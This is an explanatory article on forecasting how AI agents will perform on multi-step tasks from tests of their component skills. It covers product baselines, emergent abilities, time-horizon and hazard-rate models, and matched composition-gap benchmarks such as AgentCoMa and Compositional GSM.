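# Forecasting how AI models will perform on composite tasks from tests of the component skills

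## Stating the forecast: the parts, the whole and what counts as in advance

Forecasting performance on composite tasks means using separate tests of individual abilities to estimate how well an AI model will do a job that needs several of them. The models are mostly large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is such a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by reading files, running commands or sending messages. Companies that build models and institutes that test them often want to know how well an agent will do the full job before they have it try, and sometimes before the model exists.

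A component evaluation tests one ability or step in isolation. A composite task succeeds only if several abilities or steps work together. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) contains 206 office tasks built around work like scheduling a meeting from an email thread. To schedule the meeting, the agent has to find the right messages, work out who the participants are, check when they are free, create the calendar event and send any follow-up. An evaluator could test each skill alone, for example by giving the agent a clean set of calendars and scoring only whether it finds a free hour. The composite test starts from the user's request and scores whether the right meeting ends up in the calendar.

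The forecast depends on which quantity the evaluator takes as the part. The best agent in EmailBench, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 calls to the email and calendar software, and 99.7% of them ran without an error. It passed 33.5% of the tasks. The gap between these two figures doesn't measure the loss between parts and whole, because 99.7% is not the success rate of any of the five skills. A call can run without an error and still fetch the wrong message or book the wrong hour.

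"In isolation" also needs a precise meaning, since a step may fail only because an earlier step gave it incorrect inputs. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for agents that build data pipelines, reports three scores, of which only the Component Score is a component evaluation. It gives every step correct inputs, so an early mistake cannot affect a later step. The Cascading Failure Score runs the steps in order and gives no credit for any step that depends on a wrong result, and the Success Rate counts a pipeline only if every step is right.

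### Why evaluators predict the whole

The usual reason to forecast composite performance is the cost of measuring it directly. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) reports that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to repair, costs $1.19 per item, or roughly $600 for one pass. On 12 of the 19 simpler benchmarks priced in the paper, an item cost less than a cent. Some agent benchmarks cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost above $2,200 for a single pass of one leading model over SWE-bench Multimodal, whose software problems include images. Comparing many models multiplies these costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks.

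Rare success makes direct measurement harder still. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that if an agent completes a task with probability P, an evaluator needs 1/P runs on average to see one success. If P is one in a thousand, that means a thousand runs of a long task. Safety evaluators cannot ignore such tasks, because even a small chance of success may be unacceptable for some of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical tests use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use.

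Sometimes running the whole task would itself do harm. An agent tested on a live mailbox sends real messages, and one tested on a real cyberattack could do more damage. Evaluators may instead use a precursor test, which measures an ability thought necessary for the more worrying one. Sometimes the task can't be run because the model doesn't exist yet. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) lists who needs a forecast at that stage, including developers choosing training data and designs, policymakers who need time to prepare for dangerous abilities, and investors.

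### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Work on "predicting capabilities" covers three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

A same-model forecast predicts how an existing model will perform on a composite task after evaluators have tested it on the parts but before they have tested it on the whole. Evaluators can use the model's own component scores and the relationship between component and composite scores in other models. The crudest method, called the product baseline, multiplies the success rates of the parts. Song and colleagues instead pick 100 test items that are cheap to run and use other models' results to fit a regression that predicts agent benchmark scores from answers on those items.

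A larger-model forecast concerns a model bigger or later than any now available. Such a model has no component scores yet, so the forecaster must extrapolate from current models. Pretraining loss is the steadiest quantity to extrapolate. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and pretraining loss is the model's average error on those predictions. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%, and a loss of 1.9 nats to about 15%. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power for training, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves that hold over more than seven orders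 of magnitude.

It is much harder to predict how well a model with a given loss will perform on a particular task. The extreme case is an emergent ability, on which smaller models score at chance and larger ones score well above it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The scoring may explain part of the suddenness, since a test that accepts only a fully correct answer hides gradual improvement in the steps. Wei and colleagues considered this explanation incomplete, because similar jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Either way, a forecaster can't extrapolate the rise from scores that are all at chance,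 and predicting where it will begin is a separate research problem.

A dated forecast concerns the best model available on some future day. The evidence is the release dates and scores of leading models so far. The forecaster is also uncertain how fast companies will add computing power, how much their training methods will improve, and how much effort people will put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to draw out a model's best performance. Elicitation can matter as much as the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Where they had the data, they therefore made two forecasts for each date, one for low elicitation and one for high.

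A good record on one of these questions does not transfer to the others. For example, a formula that predicts composite scores from component scores is of limited use for next year's model, because someone must also forecast the component scores.

### Interaction and scatter

An agent that reliably finds a free hour in a clean list of calendars may do worse when the calendars are buried in a long email thread. An interaction is a change of this kind: the agent performs one part better or worse because other parts are present. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which varies the required format, the assigned persona and the urgency of a prompt, defines the quantity by subtraction:

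I = Y_actual − (Y_base + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

Here Y_base is the score with a plain prompt, each Δ is the change from adding one feature alone, and Y_actual is the score with all three. As an invented example with two features, suppose a model scores 90% with a plain prompt, 85% with only the format rule added and 87% with only the persona added. Subtracting both losses from 90% gives an expected score of 82% with both features. If the measured score is 70%, the interaction is −12 points.

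If an interaction causes the same 12-point loss on new tasks, an evaluator can measure the loss once and subtract it from later forecasts. This correction is less useful when the loss varies between tasks with no pattern that anyone can find. If the loss is 2 points on one task and 22 on the next, subtracting 12 points from both forecasts corrects their average but leaves each one off by 10 points.

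Effects seem to add in some cases and interact in others. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) covers 64 combinations of model, added instructions and surrounding software on each benchmark. It compares how well a purely additive formula and one with pairwise interactions predict each combination's result from the others. Interactions appeared in a minority of matched cases, but their direction was systematic enough to show that effects don't always simply add.

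Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, looked for stability more directly. They scored 15 models on seven general abilities, such as reasoning and the use of long documents, and on seven things an agent does while serving simulated bank customers, such as planning, monitoring progress and recovering from errors. They predicted each model's agent scores from its ability scores, using a formula fitted only to models from other families, and recorded the gap between the predicted and actual scores. Overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.7 points below its prediction and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 8.0 above. To see whether the gaps were similar on different tasks, they split the tasks into groups of 37 and 56 and computed the gaps separately in each. The two rankings of models by overall gap had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 means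 the same order and 0 means no relation, but for recovery from errors the correlation was 0.01.

So a forecaster who had measured the overall gap on one group of banking tasks could have used it to improve predictions on the other, but could not have done the same for recovery. However, the 95% interval around the 0.80 runs from 0.30 to 0.84, the study covers one domain, and recovery scores exist only for runs in which something had already gone wrong. The gap can also include more than an interaction, because both groups of tasks relied on the same ability scores. A flaw in those scores would affect both groups and look like a stable trait of the model.

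### What to fix before judging a forecast

A forecast such as "the next model will manage half of these tasks" can be judged right or wrong depending on choices made afterwards, so the forecaster has to settle the following beforehand.

- The version of the task set. The best EmailBench agent passed 33.5% of all 206 tasks, but 28.3% of the 152 that remained after Singh and colleagues removed those with known mismatches in tools or user data.
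- The criterion of success. In one EmailBench run the agent satisfied all six automatic checks and still failed, because it ran out of steps before finishing the job. The forecaster should also say whether the forecast is for an average or for single items. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), conventional benchmark scores have shown limited power to predict the outcome on an individual item.
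- Elicitation, including the computing budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimated horizon of the leading models on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at 80% success.
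- The number of attempts. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time, independently on each try, succeeds at least once in five tries 83% of the time. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work described in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), allows five attempts per task and records the fraction that succeed, which is a different quantity from "at least once".
- The date, both of the outcome and of the information behind the forecast. A backtest checks a method on past data using only what was known at the time of the forecast, and a single later result in the fitting data spoils it.
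- A simple rival forecast, such as "no change" or "the average of earlier models".

The rival forecast is often hard to beat, and it is easy to leave out. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast the later course of runs from their early part. Across the data sources, none of the models consistently beat the guess that the last value would not change. A forecast can also beat its rival and still be inaccurate. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of an unwanted output from any one query in a large batch. Their method missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler curve. It was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so some of the remaining misses must have been very large.

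### Measuring the miss

The commonest measure of error is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. For n forecasts,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)² ]

RMSE squares each miss, so large misses count for more. Four forecasts that miss by 2, 2, 2 and 10 points have an average miss of 4 points and an RMSE of 5.3. An RMSE is hard to interpret without a rival forecast's RMSE for comparison. When Guo and colleagues predicted final task scores from general ability scores, their RMSE was 8.18 points on a 100-point scale, while guessing the average score of the models used for fitting gave 10.40. The ability scores therefore improved the forecast, but removed only about a fifth of the error.

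RMSE measures the error in single best guesses. To express uncertainty, a forecaster also gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, so 90% intervals should contain about nine in ten. Very wide intervals can achieve high coverage without being informative, which is why *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting, also scores sharpness, or how narrow the intervals are. Many forecasts of benchmark scores have come without intervals. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives intervals for untested models and contrasts this with earlier work that gave only point predictions.

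Poor coverage can reveal a wrong assumption. Højmark and colleagues estimated success rates on ten tasks by combining the rates for successive steps, and put a 97.5% interval around each estimate. One of the ten true rates fell outside its interval when they counted a run as successful only if the agent completed every step in the prescribed order, but seven did when they judged runs by the final answer alone. The intervals accounted for sampling error from the limited number of runs, but not for agents reaching the answer by another route.

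Papers most often present correlation across models as evidence, but it is the weakest of the three kinds. It measures whether models that score high on the parts also tend to score high on the whole. If every forecast were exactly 20 points too high, the correlation would still be perfect. A higher correlation can also come with larger errors, as in Song and colleagues' results. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecasts missed by 2.09 points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.67. On SWT-bench, where agents write tests that expose software bugs, the correlation was 0.89 and the average miss was 5.12 points.

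A correlation computed over models whose composite scores are already known describes past results. To make a forecast, someone has to fix the formula and then apply it to a model that wasn't used to fit it. Song and colleagues did this by leaving out one of their 14 models at a time, though close relatives sometimes stayed in. For example, the formula tested on Claude Opus 4.6 was fitted partly on Claude Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues left out whole families, which is a harder test and probably closer to forecasting how a new developer's model will perform. Neither procedure restricts the fitting to models released before the one being tested, and Song and colleagues warn that their errors may grow when a new model differs substantially from those used for fitting.

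## A first estimate from the success rates of the parts

The product baseline, which multiplies the success rates of the parts, starts from a rule of probability that always holds:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose an agent finds the right email thread (A) in 90% of runs and, in the runs where it has found the thread, books the right hour (B) 80% of the time. It then does both in 72% of runs. An evaluator with only component scores doesn't know P(B given A). The isolated test of B gives P(B), the success rate when someone hands the agent the correct thread. The product baseline uses P(B) instead. For n parts with success rates p₁ to pₙ,

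product baseline = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

which becomes pⁿ if every part has the same rate p.

The substitution is exact if the parts are independent, meaning that success at A doesn't change the probability of success at B, and if the agent does each part as well within the full task as it does in isolation. The formula also assumes that the agent succeeds at the full task if and only if it succeeds at every part.

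Small changes in the parts produce large changes in the product. In a ten-step task, a step success rate of 0.90 gives a baseline of 0.35, a rate of 0.95 gives 0.60 and a rate of 0.99 gives 0.90. A model that improves smoothly from 0.90 to 0.99 on each step therefore goes from failing about two times in three to succeeding nine times in ten. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

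H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a per-step success rate of p = 0.90 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. That task length rises to about 14 steps at p = 0.95 and about 69 at p = 0.99.

The same steepness magnifies measurement errors. If an agent passes 95 of 100 trials of a step, a 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. The baseline for ten such steps could then be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Forecasting long tasks therefore takes many more trials of each step than comparing models does.

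### When tasks differ in difficulty

Averaging step success over a set of tasks can make the estimate too low, even if the steps within each task are independent. Suppose half the tasks have a step success rate of 1.0 and half have 0.8. The average is still 0.90, so the baseline for ten steps is still 35%. But the agent completes all of the easy tasks and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 55%. When step success rates differ between tasks like this, the true rate is always above the baseline, because the failed steps are concentrated in the hard tasks and more tasks have no failures.

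Repeated runs suggest that real tasks differ in this way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. These figures are for whole runs, not steps, but an evaluator who pools step scores across such tasks will probably have the same problem.

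To correct this, the evaluator should multiply the step rates within each task, or within each group of similar tasks, before averaging the results. The evaluator should also use each step's own rate, because averaging unequal steps causes the opposite error and makes the estimate too high. If nine steps have a success rate of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.45, the average rate of 0.90 gives an estimate of 0.35 for all ten steps, but the product of the actual rates is 0.28.

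### Bounds that don't need independence

The component rates still limit the result when nobody knows how the parts depend on each other. For two parts with success rates p and q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both succeed) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper bound holds because the agent can't succeed at both parts more often than it succeeds at the harder one. The composite rate reaches the lower bound when no run fails at both parts. The first part then fails in a share 1 − p of the runs and the second fails in a separate share 1 − q, so both succeed in the remaining p + q − 1. If both rates are 0.90, the composite rate lies between 0.80 and 0.90, and the product baseline is 0.81.

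With more parts, the lower bound is one minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that is negative, and the upper bound is the lowest single rate. Ten steps at 0.90 give a range from 0 to 0.90, which is nearly useless. Ten steps at 0.99 give a range from 0.90 to 0.99, and the product baseline, 0.904, is close to the lower bound. Dependence between very reliable steps can therefore raise the composite rate well above the baseline but can lower it only slightly. If an evaluator measures 0.70 on a task with ten steps at 0.99, and the component scores are accurate, the agent must have done some steps worse in the full task than in isolation.

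Even these bounds fail if the agent can succeed without completing the parts as tested. It may take another route, as happened in several of the ten tasks that Højmark and colleagues studied. It may also recover from a mistake. An agent that books the right hour on 60% of first attempts, and notices and corrects half of its errors, ends up with the right hour 80% of the time, so the first-attempt rate is not an upper bound on success at the whole task.

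The other cause of failure is that the agent performs the parts differently in combination. To isolate this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Models were much more accurate at looking up numbers alone, or adding them alone, than at doing both. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth turn even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

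Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the length problem but not the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect.

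Longer text and earlier errors both lower step accuracy, but they bias a forecast in opposite directions. The product rule needs the success rate of each step given that all earlier steps succeeded. Longer text lowers that rate, so an evaluator who tests only the first step will forecast too high. Earlier errors don't lower it, because they affect only runs that have already failed, at least when scoring requires every step to be right. An evaluator who averages step accuracy over entire runs includes the steps after an error and may forecast too low.

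In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared a version of the baseline with the results of ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long people need for them, and treated a task of 5 to 30 minutes as two short tasks and one of 30 to 120 minutes as four. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the short tasks, so its baseline for the 5-to-30-minute group was 29%, but it completed only 12% of those tasks. Qwen3 30B had a baseline of 33% for the 30-to-120-minute group and completed 22%.

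Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the baseline, and suggest that errors are positively correlated because a confused agent stays confused. But if the step rates stay the same, positive correlation would raise the success rate by concentrating failures in fewer runs. Their own results for the 30-to-120-minute tasks also conflict with that conclusion, since eight of the ten models did better than the fourth power of their short-task rate. DeepSeek V3 completed 85% against a baseline of 74%, and Mistral Small 3.2 completed 63% against 30%. These comparisons are weak evidence either way, because the short tasks are not parts of the long ones and the multipliers of two and four are rough assumptions.

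### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The steep rise of pⁿ offers an explanation for the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues collected. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's average error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then

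p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, accuracy is approximately p^L. A gentler score counts the wrong tokens, and its expected value is about L × (1 − p).

For a five-digit sum with one token per digit, the two scores behave as follows.

| Probability of a correct digit | Share of answers fully correct | Average number of wrong digits |
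|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, while the share of correct answers starts near zero and then climbs quickly. On a test with only 20 or 30 questions, a model with a 3% success rate would often score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

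They tested this on four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, the scores improved smoothly. When they still measured accuracy but generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

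Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

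Multiplying the parts' success rates explains the arithmetic results well, but it doesn't explain results on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a threshold on such tests that remained when they changed the scoring method. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and compared pretraining loss with results on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats.

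Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option on two of those four, the exam sets MMLU and C-Eval, and found that it stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only from worse than 0.75 towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can improve this much just by becoming less confident in wrong answers. Snell and colleagues also found emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when they used a continuous score based on probabilities. They add that the result people care about is often all-or-nothing anyway.

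So the choice of metric explains some jumps, but probably not all. Forecasters can learn most from tasks whose parts can be scored separately and are improving while the score on the whole task is still near zero. A continuous score on the final answer won't always show this improvement. For example, if a model must understand a question, recall a fact and match it to an option, its probability of choosing the right letter could stay at chance until it can do all three. The 2.2 threshold also can't be applied directly to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens.

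### Watching the parts and the whole during training

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) designed their own task in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, so they could measure every part directly. They trained diffusion models, a type of image generator, to draw a shape that was either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. They trained on only four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that change one of its attributes. They then asked the models for the other four. The small blue triangle was the hardest because it differs in at least two attributes from everything in the training images.

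Three simple classifiers, one each for shape, colour and size, scored the images automatically. Accuracy on a combination was the product of the probabilities they gave to the three requested attributes. At around the 20th pass through the data, the model learned the combinations that differed from the training images in one attribute. It learned to draw the small blue triangle at around the 40th, and the product rose suddenly, while an additive score for the same images rose more smoothly.

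The suddenness comes partly from the measure itself, because Okawa and colleagues defined success as a product. The experiment therefore can't show independently that the abilities multiply, but it does show that colour held the model back. The model drew rough shapes and sizes early but kept using red, the most common colour in the training set, until late in training. Someone watching only the combined score would have seen little progress and would have needed the three separate scores to know that colour was the obstacle.

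Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of the timing. Each of n basic abilities has a probability p of being learned at each training step, independently of the others, and the model never forgets one. The probability that it has all n after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

A full set of abilities tends to appear later and more abruptly than a single ability. If each missing ability independently has a 5% chance of appearing at each step (p = 0.05), a single ability has a 64% chance of being present after 20 steps, but a set of five has only an 11% chance. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 79%.

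They repeated the work on photographs of faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. The model mostly learned combinations further from the training images later, though it learned one early, which they attribute to an imbalance between men and women in the data. In another experiment with the shapes, they chose training combinations that were not neighbours, and the model failed to separate size from shape. It drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not reliably fix this. The product baseline has no meaning for such a model, because it has not learned shape and size as separate abilities.

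### A constant failure rate for long tasks

Many long tasks have no agreed list of steps to multiply. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, divides them by time instead. If an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of work, and any failure is final, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here λ is the failure rate, t is the task's length in minutes of human expert time, and T₅₀ is the agent's time horizon at 50% success. The formula is the product baseline for a task with very many equal steps. Doubling the task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks.

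One measurement of T₅₀ then gives a forecast for tasks of every other length. The time horizon at 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, compared with the 19 minutes the formula predicts at 80%.

Ord drew exponential curves, which assume a constant failure rate, over METR's results for six agents on a suite of 170 tasks. The curves fitted about as well overall as METR's own, which have two adjustable numbers instead of one, but Ord made no formal statistical comparison. Two patterns in the data already suggested that the failure rate isn't constant. METR's paper on these results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate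 implies about three times shorter. People also completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant rate implies that they would complete only about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a fit of the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k:

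S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k matters most when a task requires high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 99% horizon of 52 seconds under a constant rate, but about 3 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, so Ord regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

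Zhao disputes that these curves show what happens inside a task. As Ord had noted in a footnote to the original paper, k can also be below 1 when each task has a constant failure rate but the rates differ between tasks. In the earlier example with step success rates of 1.0 and 0.8, 10% of all runs fail at the first step. At the eleventh step, only about 2% of the surviving runs fail because nearly all of them are on easy tasks, although the failure rate has not changed on any single task.

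Zhao shows that repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2t. If failure rates fall during a task, the length at which one run has that same chance of success is more than 2t, and if they rise, it is less. In METR's data, no 95% interval from Zhao's main analyses lay entirely on the side of falling rates. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the intervals for the five strongest models in the earlier of two data releases lay entirely on the side of rising rates.

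The evidence for rising rates is weaker in the later release, and it disappears for all ten of the strongest models if Zhao includes only tasks on which METR timed people, not those with estimated times. The method also assumes that short and long tasks have the same distribution of difficulty, and that a long task is like a short one continued. The results would look the same if longer tasks were simply harder for agents per minute of human time. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

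Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did something close to this with synthetic tasks and nine older models. A constant failure rate per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. That average includes steps taken after a mistake, so it doesn't prove that the failure rate rises in runs that have been error-free so far. Comparing whole-task success at different lengths avoids this problem. In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. A constant failure rate would imply 76% success with 16 links, but the model succeeded in 13% of those runs.

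## Measuring what changes when skills are combined

If an agent does worse on a whole task than the product baseline predicts, it may be doing the parts worse together than apart. Or the component tests may have been easier than the matching parts of the whole task. A matched test makes the second explanation less likely because its component tests and whole task use the same material.

Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 260 questions of this kind by hand for *AgentCoMa*. In one, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all the electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet. To work out how many items go in, the model must pick out the electrical items and then add up their numbers, which gives 5.

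Each step also has its own question. The commonsense question lists the same tools without numbers and asks which go into the cabinet. The arithmetic question keeps the numbers, names the drill, the extension cords and the leaf blower as the items to store, and asks how many there are in total. Because the arithmetic question supplies the correct tools, a mistake in the commonsense step can't affect the arithmetic score.

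The evaluator should keep everything else the same across the three questions, including the model, tools, token budget, number of attempts and strictness of grading. The worked examples in the prompt can also matter. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly older open models and found that adding examples of the simple tasks lowered accuracy on the combined task.

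### Two ways to calculate the gap

The composition gap is the measured success rate on the combination minus the rate that the component scores imply. Researchers calculate the implied rate in two ways:

gap from the product baseline = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

gap from the both-solved share = S_comp − S_both

S_comp is accuracy on the combined questions, S₁ and S₂ are the accuracies on the two parts, and S_both is the share of items on which the model solved both parts when tested on each separately. A negative gap means the model did worse on the combination than its component scores imply.

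Interest in the both-solved comparison goes back to *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022), which looked for questions that a model got wrong although it could answer both sub-questions. The more open-ended *Skill-Mix* (2023) has a model write a short text that shows several randomly chosen language skills at once, so evaluators can see how success changes as they add skills.

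The choice of comparison can change the sign of the gap. Alazraki and colleagues also tested models on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step factual questions. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 63.2% of the first steps and 45.6% of the second steps. Multiplying these rates gives a product baseline of 28.8%. The model correctly answered 36.8% of the combined questions, which is 8.0 points above that baseline but 5.6 points below the 42.4% of questions for which it had solved both steps separately.

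The two baselines differ because the model tended to answer both steps correctly on the same questions. S_both includes this overlap, which multiplying the averages ignores. With one attempt at each part, S_both therefore corrects the product baseline for differences in difficulty between items. It is usually the better comparison, but it requires results for individual items, and many published benchmarks give only averages.

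Luck can still mislead an evaluator who examines individual failures. A model with a 50% chance of solving each part will solve both parts of a quarter of the items, and will often fail the combination even if combining the parts adds no difficulty. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore counts an item only if the model stably knows the component facts. This rule removed 15–44% of the cases a looser check would have accepted.

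Allowing several attempts can by itself create a gap between scores on separate parts and scores on their combination. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an example with two independent parts, each with a 50% success rate, and two attempts. The model solves a given part at least once with probability 0.75, so it solves both in separate tests with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. To solve the combination, it must get both parts right in the same attempt, which has a probability of 0.25. Its chance of doing so at least once in two attempts is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, which is 12.5 points lower, even though its success rate on each part is the same.

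### Chained arithmetic and mixed reasoning

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, built a matched test called Compositional GSM from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first, X, replaced a number in the second. In one pair, X is the number of female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands, which is 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker is X cubic inches, a quarter the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's. Timothy's locker is therefore 48 cubic inches.

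They tested each model on 1,200 first problems, 1,200 second problems with the correct X filled in, and the 1,200 chained pairs. They calculated the gap from the product baseline:

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

Most models fell below the baseline, and the shortfall was larger for small, cheap and maths-specialised models. In four model families, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times the more expensive model's. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on the separate school problems but fell well behind on the pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved fewer than 60% of the pairs, even though it scored above 80% on a set of competition problems, most of which were harder than a pair of school problems.

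Hosseini and colleagues considered whether memorisation of GSM8K explained models' trouble with paired problems. It seems unlikely to be the main cause, because most models did about as well on the second problems alone, whose numbers were new, as on the originals. Some models made more mistakes on the first problem when a second one followed it. Models also had trouble with the second problem when it depended on the first, even after solving the first correctly. When the second problem didn't depend on the first, having both in the prompt did little harm.

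AgentCoMa found larger gaps by combining different kinds of reasoning. Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open models on 180 of their questions. Median accuracy was above 85% on each step, and the models solved both steps separately in nearly 75% of cases, but median accuracy on the combined questions was 42%.

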